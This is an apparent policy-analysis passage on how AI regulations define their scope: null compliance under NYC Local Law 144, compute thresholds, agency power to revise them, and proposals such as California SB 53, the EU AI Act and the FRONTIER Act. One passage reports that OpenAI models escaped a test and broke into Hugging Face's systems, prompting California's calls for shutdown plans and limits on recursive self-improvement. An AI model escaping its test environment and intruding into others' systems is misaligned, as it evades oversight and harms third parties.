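Bommasani and colleagues had New York City's Local Law 144 in mind when they warned California about "null compliance". Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain software for choosing job candidates to have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants.

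The law applies only if the software will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which has to publish an audit.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't apply. *Auditing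 the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

When the researchers asked employers about their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study seems to have complied just in case, publishing an audit with a long disclaimer that said its tool was not the kind the law covers.

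Unclear scope wasn't the only reason for the low numbers. A published audit that showed bias could help someone sue the employer under federal law. Some auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to publish them. The sample also came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers.

Employers also faced little risk of enforcement if they misjudged the scope. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's audit of how the city enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department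 in charge. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement and advises employers to review all their hiring software with a lawyer, because coverage is "highly fact-specific".

Public bodies also interpret unclear rules in their own favour. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports on another audit by the comptroller, which examined state agencies that had to interpret New York's AI policy for themselves. One agency wasn't sure whether the policy covered an AI companion for older people. The motor vehicle department exempted its facial recognition system from review, although the state's guidelines clearly defined such systems as AI.

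### Products that companies withhold

It is hard to find evidence that companies withhold products because of unclear scope alone. One employer told the New York researchers that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in the city, to comply with the law. It seems to have done this to avoid the law's duties, not because it was unsure whether they applied.

Tao and colleagues mention that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. The uncertainty could be about any of several laws, and about either what they require or whom they cover. Meta trains large models itself, so it almost certainly knew that the EU meant its rules on such models for companies like Meta. The case is therefore weak evidence of how an unclear scope affects a firm that licenses a model for a customer-service program.

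appliedAI heard from vendors, before the Act was final, that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. This fits the invented example of a feature worth $40,000, but the vendors were selling AI, and their customers may have feared the cost of high-risk duties more than the uncertainty. Companies also rarely announce features that they decided not to build.

Researchers could learn more by comparing similar products before and after a regulator clarifies a definition without changing the duties. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI might allow such a comparison. If companies then released products they had been holding back, and makers of products unaffected by the guidelines did not, unclear scope would be a likely cause of the delay.

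### Who benefits from a vague scope

Companies that complain about an unclear scope usually want a narrower one too. SIIA and BSA, the software associations that wrote to the G7 governments, asked for definitions that would exclude most of their members' products. But a clear definition can be broad. If the G7 code applied to "any program that generates text", the customer-service company would know it was covered, and would probably like that less than the present wording. Complaints about vagueness are therefore weak evidence that companies want clarity for its own sake.

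Vagueness can also help companies. Local Law 144, for example, let employers decide whether it applied to them. Better wording wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the city's three tests are already fairly specific but depend on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which only the employer knows. An employer can also avoid being covered by telling its recruiters to give the score and the interview equal weight. A developer can similarly avoid a compute threshold by keeping its training run just below it, though few makers of ordinary software would ever come near one.

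There is a more principled case for leaving some terms open. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty under the EU Act lets different groups negotiate what abstract requirements mean, for example in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. This is a good argument for leaving open how a company should carry out a duty, such as how much testing a refund chatbot needs. It is a much weaker argument for leaving open who has the duty, because a company that doesn't know a rule applies to it has little reason to join the negotiation.

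## How can the line be moved as the technology changes?

A clear threshold helps companies only while it picks out the right models. Any fixed amount of training compute goes out of date as algorithms improve and training runs grow, so someone must be able to change it. The United States had the same problem with supercomputers in the 1990s, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts. Export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

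A legislature can write the number into the statute or have an agency set it by regulation. A number in a statute is predictable, and companies have fewer grounds for challenging it in court, but changing it takes another act. An agency can usually move faster, and its staff can learn more about AI than legislators, who have to deal with every other subject too, but the staff are not elected. American laws often combine the two methods, with a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one in a regulation.

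### Legal limits on American agencies

To change a regulation, a federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, and publish a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. Getting to the final rule can take from several months to several years, and a White House review typically adds several months for rules with large economic effects. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fifteenfold in 18 months. Even if a compute threshold was right when the agency proposed it, it could be far too high by the time it took effect.

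An agency can skip the comments or the waiting period for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline. But the comments are useful. An agency that proposed to count synthetic data, for example, would want to hear from developers how they generate it.

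Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a statute. In the lawsuit over "small electric motors", the court found the phrase ambiguous and accepted the Department of Energy's definition because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this approach, called *Chevron* deference, in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court today would decide for itself whose definition fitted the statute better, unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the department. A federal law that used the term "frontier model" without saying who could define it in detail would be open to a similar lawsuit.

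Congress can largely avoid this problem by explicitly telling an agency to define the term. Two other doctrines limit how much authority Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet at present, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. But Justice Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions itself, and the court may adopt a stricter test. Under the major questions doctrine, which the court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for anything of great economic or political significance.

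*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives an example of how this could stop an agency from updating a definition. Suppose Congress sets up licensing for frontier models and lets an agency define the "technical conditions", and the agency uses a compute threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of AI system reaches the frontier with little compute, so the agency adds a capability test. A court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised the expansion. The example seems more plausible now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute some of its leading models needed.

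Congress would probably be safest with a statute that gives a starting number and a purpose, and explicitly lets a named agency change both the number and what it measures. An agency that could change only the number couldn't fix the problem if compute became as poor a measure as theoretical operations did for supercomputers. Legislators might try to avoid delegation by using a phrase that never goes out of date, such as "the most advanced models", but that would risk breaking the rule against vague laws, especially if the law carries penalties.

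### The European Commission's power and California's annual report

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Center for Data Innovation compared the frontier laws in late August 2026.

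The Commission can manage for some time without using this power, because it can designate individual models and hear developers' challenges to the presumption of systemic risk. But each case takes staff time, so moving the threshold will be easier if dozens of developers bring challenges.

The EU's rules for smaller models are easier to change than the 10^25 threshold. The 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for modifiers appear only in the Commission's guidelines, which it can revise without a delegated act. This matters more to the office company, because a stricter rule for modifiers could cover its fine-tuning on business letters.

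California's legislators considered similar flexibility twice and rejected it the second time. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's summary. An earlier version of Senate Bill 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators replaced this power with an annual report in which the Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The federal doctrines on delegation didn't force this choice, because they limit only Congress's power to delegate.

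The first of these reports is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report must advise on whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also lists what the department should consider: the test should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify the result, and developers should preferably be able to tell before they start training whether the law will cover them.

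Compute is hard for outsiders to verify, but it allows early and simple decisions. The list therefore gives the department reasons to keep using compute even if the department concludes that it no longer identifies the best models.

The procedure is also slow. The governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. If the department recommended a new definition in January 2027 and legislators acted at the same pace, the definition would take effect a year later, in January 2028.

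### California's November report

A separate Californian review appeared before the Department of Technology's report was due. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) after several alarming incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, and published its report on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

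- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

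The governor's list has no new compute threshold, but its first recommendation could change the scope of California's rules much more than a new threshold would. "All AI companies" might include the office company, which could hardly arrange independent testing during the training of a model that another firm had already trained. Elsewhere the governor's office says the oversight is for "powerful AI models", so it probably had frontier developers in mind. Legislators will have to decide which phrase to turn into a definition. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

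People have given different explanations of why Senate Bill 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. That could refer to compute or to harm, because the law requires reports of most incidents only if somebody dies or is injured. If the reason was that nobody was hurt, a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable. The recommendation to report more kinds of incident would address that problem more directly.

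### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53 but described the bill's 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient and so more of its models fall between the two figures. This expectation makes the proposal more credible, although Anthropic is also rich enough to afford compliance more easily than most companies. California's AB 1, introduced in December, would adopt the 10^25 figure.

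OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. It had opposed Senate Bill 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The best-known objection to the lower figure came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. In a post on 17 October, Sacks criticised a bill circulating in Congress that classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that, although some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post.

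Sacks is right that more and more companies will be able to afford such a model. In 2024, Clark estimated that a run of 10^25 operations cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could already afford. But the cost of training matters less if a law's duties also depend on the company's size. AB 1's strictest duties apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, enough for ten such runs at Clark's price. A start-up that had trained one model just above 10^25 operations would probably spend far less than that. The objection is stronger against a law whose heaviest duties depend on compute alone.

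McCandlish worries about missing strong models, and Sacks worries about covering mediocre ones. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer strong models but cover more mediocre ones. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of Senate Bill 53 depends on California updating its definition to reflect the growing capabilities of companies entering the market. This suggests raising the threshold rather than lowering it.

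The Center for Data Innovation would replace the number with a test of capability. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop a definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. The definition would cover capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, so a model that was good at poetry but useless for cyberattacks might be excluded. This would address both errors, but it would also have the difficulties of capability tests.

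Congress would also have to say whether the federal body's definition was binding, because the body sets standards and is not a regulator. Congress would need to authorise a capability test clearly enough to survive a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Consulting companies would give the firms with the most to gain a say in which models were covered, so the body would need to publish the reasons for its decisions.

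CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disputes over definitions may seem small but have often been significant obstacles to legislation. In its comparison of state bills up to June 2026, the more modest bills became law and the most demanding ones failed to gain support.

### Two federal proposals

Both main federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as Senate Bill 53. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In December 2026, Newsweek reported that nobody had formally introduced it.

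The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of the same framework and got further. Its six sponsors, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that federal officials could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to consider the bill in September and to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

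The table compares who could change the threshold under these and earlier measures.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force |
| Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, with yearly advice | In force |
| Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 | A state agency, every year from 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |
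| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The Department of Commerce | Revoked in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Federal officials, by rule | Introduced, not passed |

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would similarly set a 10^26 threshold that a commission could adjust.

The power to adjust the threshold matters more if a federal law overrides state laws. At present, Illinois or New York can lower its threshold if California doesn't, and a developer that sells nationally has to follow the strictest version. Under the Great American AI Act draft, states might have to accept an outdated federal threshold for three years. That override is much easier to defend if a federal agency can adjust the threshold in the meantime.

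### Automatic adjustment

Legislators can avoid repeated votes by writing changes to a threshold into the law in advance. Tax thresholds often rise with inflation, and the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* adjusted its dollar amounts the same way. This works well for money because prices change slowly and governments already measure them. With inflation at 3 percent a year, a fixed revenue threshold of $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

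A compute threshold is harder to adjust because it isn't clear which way it should move. If a law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. The table starts from 10^26 and uses the sixfold rate for algorithms and the 4.3-fold annual growth in training compute that Our World in Data reports.

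| Years from now | Falling, to cover the same abilities | Rising, to cover the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^27 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 17,000. Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for before choosing a formula. They would also be relying on the assumed rates, which could be wrong. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the correct figure in the falling column after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24, eight times the formula's figure. A law could limit this error by letting an agency correct the rate each year.

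The version of Senate Bill 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second clause would have extended the bill to models trained with less and less compute as algorithms improved, without needing a formula. But someone would have had to decide what counted as similar performance, and the final version replaced the clause with a $100 million cost condition. This condition kept the bill from covering cheap models, but without the earlier clause, the bill could miss strong models trained with little compute.

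Another way to keep a definition current is to cover only models that regulators don't yet understand. American law on toxic chemicals does something similar by defining a "new" substance as one that is not on an official list of those already manufactured. If AI regulators kept a similar list, a model would leave the frontier category once they knew its capabilities and risks well enough. That would suit rules about testing for unknown dangers but not rules about known ones, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid would still be dangerous after regulators had confirmed it.

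### Expiry dates, safe harbours, rulings and grace periods

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a threshold again. But if California's definition of "frontier model" lapsed after two years unless the legislature renewed it, opponents of the law could end its duties by delaying the renewal, because without a definition the duties would apply to no one. Senate Bill 1047 took a safer approach and kept the original thresholds in force until the agency adopted new ones. An expiry date is more useful for exemptions and temporary overrides of state law, because a deadlock there would restore the protection.

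A safe harbour protects a company that followed a specified procedure, even if its answer is wrong. Suppose the office company fine-tunes a model, asks its supplier in writing how much compute the original training took, and calculates that its own work is below the EU's one-third threshold. If the supplier's figure was false, a safe harbour would spare the company a fine and give it time to comply. The same protection would be too generous for the supplier, which has the training records and could choose whichever estimate kept it below the line. This protection should therefore depend on what a company could reasonably have found out.

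Companies could also ask for a ruling in advance, as taxpayers can in many countries. A developer would describe its planned training run, and the regulator would say whether the law would apply. This fits California's aim of letting developers know before training starts whether the law applies to them, and it is practical because few developers are near the frontier. Thousands of software companies could overwhelm the same office, but many of them would have the same question, which the regulator could answer with one published ruling. For example, it could rule that a company does not take on a model developer's duties by building a writing feature on another firm's unmodified model.

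A ruling should lapse if the facts change or the regulator moves the threshold. A ruling also needs someone with the authority to issue it, which the G7 code lacks.

Grace periods are useful whenever a threshold moves, because some companies become covered without having done anything new. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a developer with a model trained at 4 × 10^25 would need time to write a safety framework and perhaps to hire staff. It would need much less time to start reporting serious incidents.

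A new line is harder to apply to models already on the market. A developer may no longer have the records needed to calculate how much compute it used to train a model in 2023, and a full set of tests may not be worth the cost if few people still use the model. The EU gave providers of older general-purpose models two years to comply, and some of those models will have been replaced by then.
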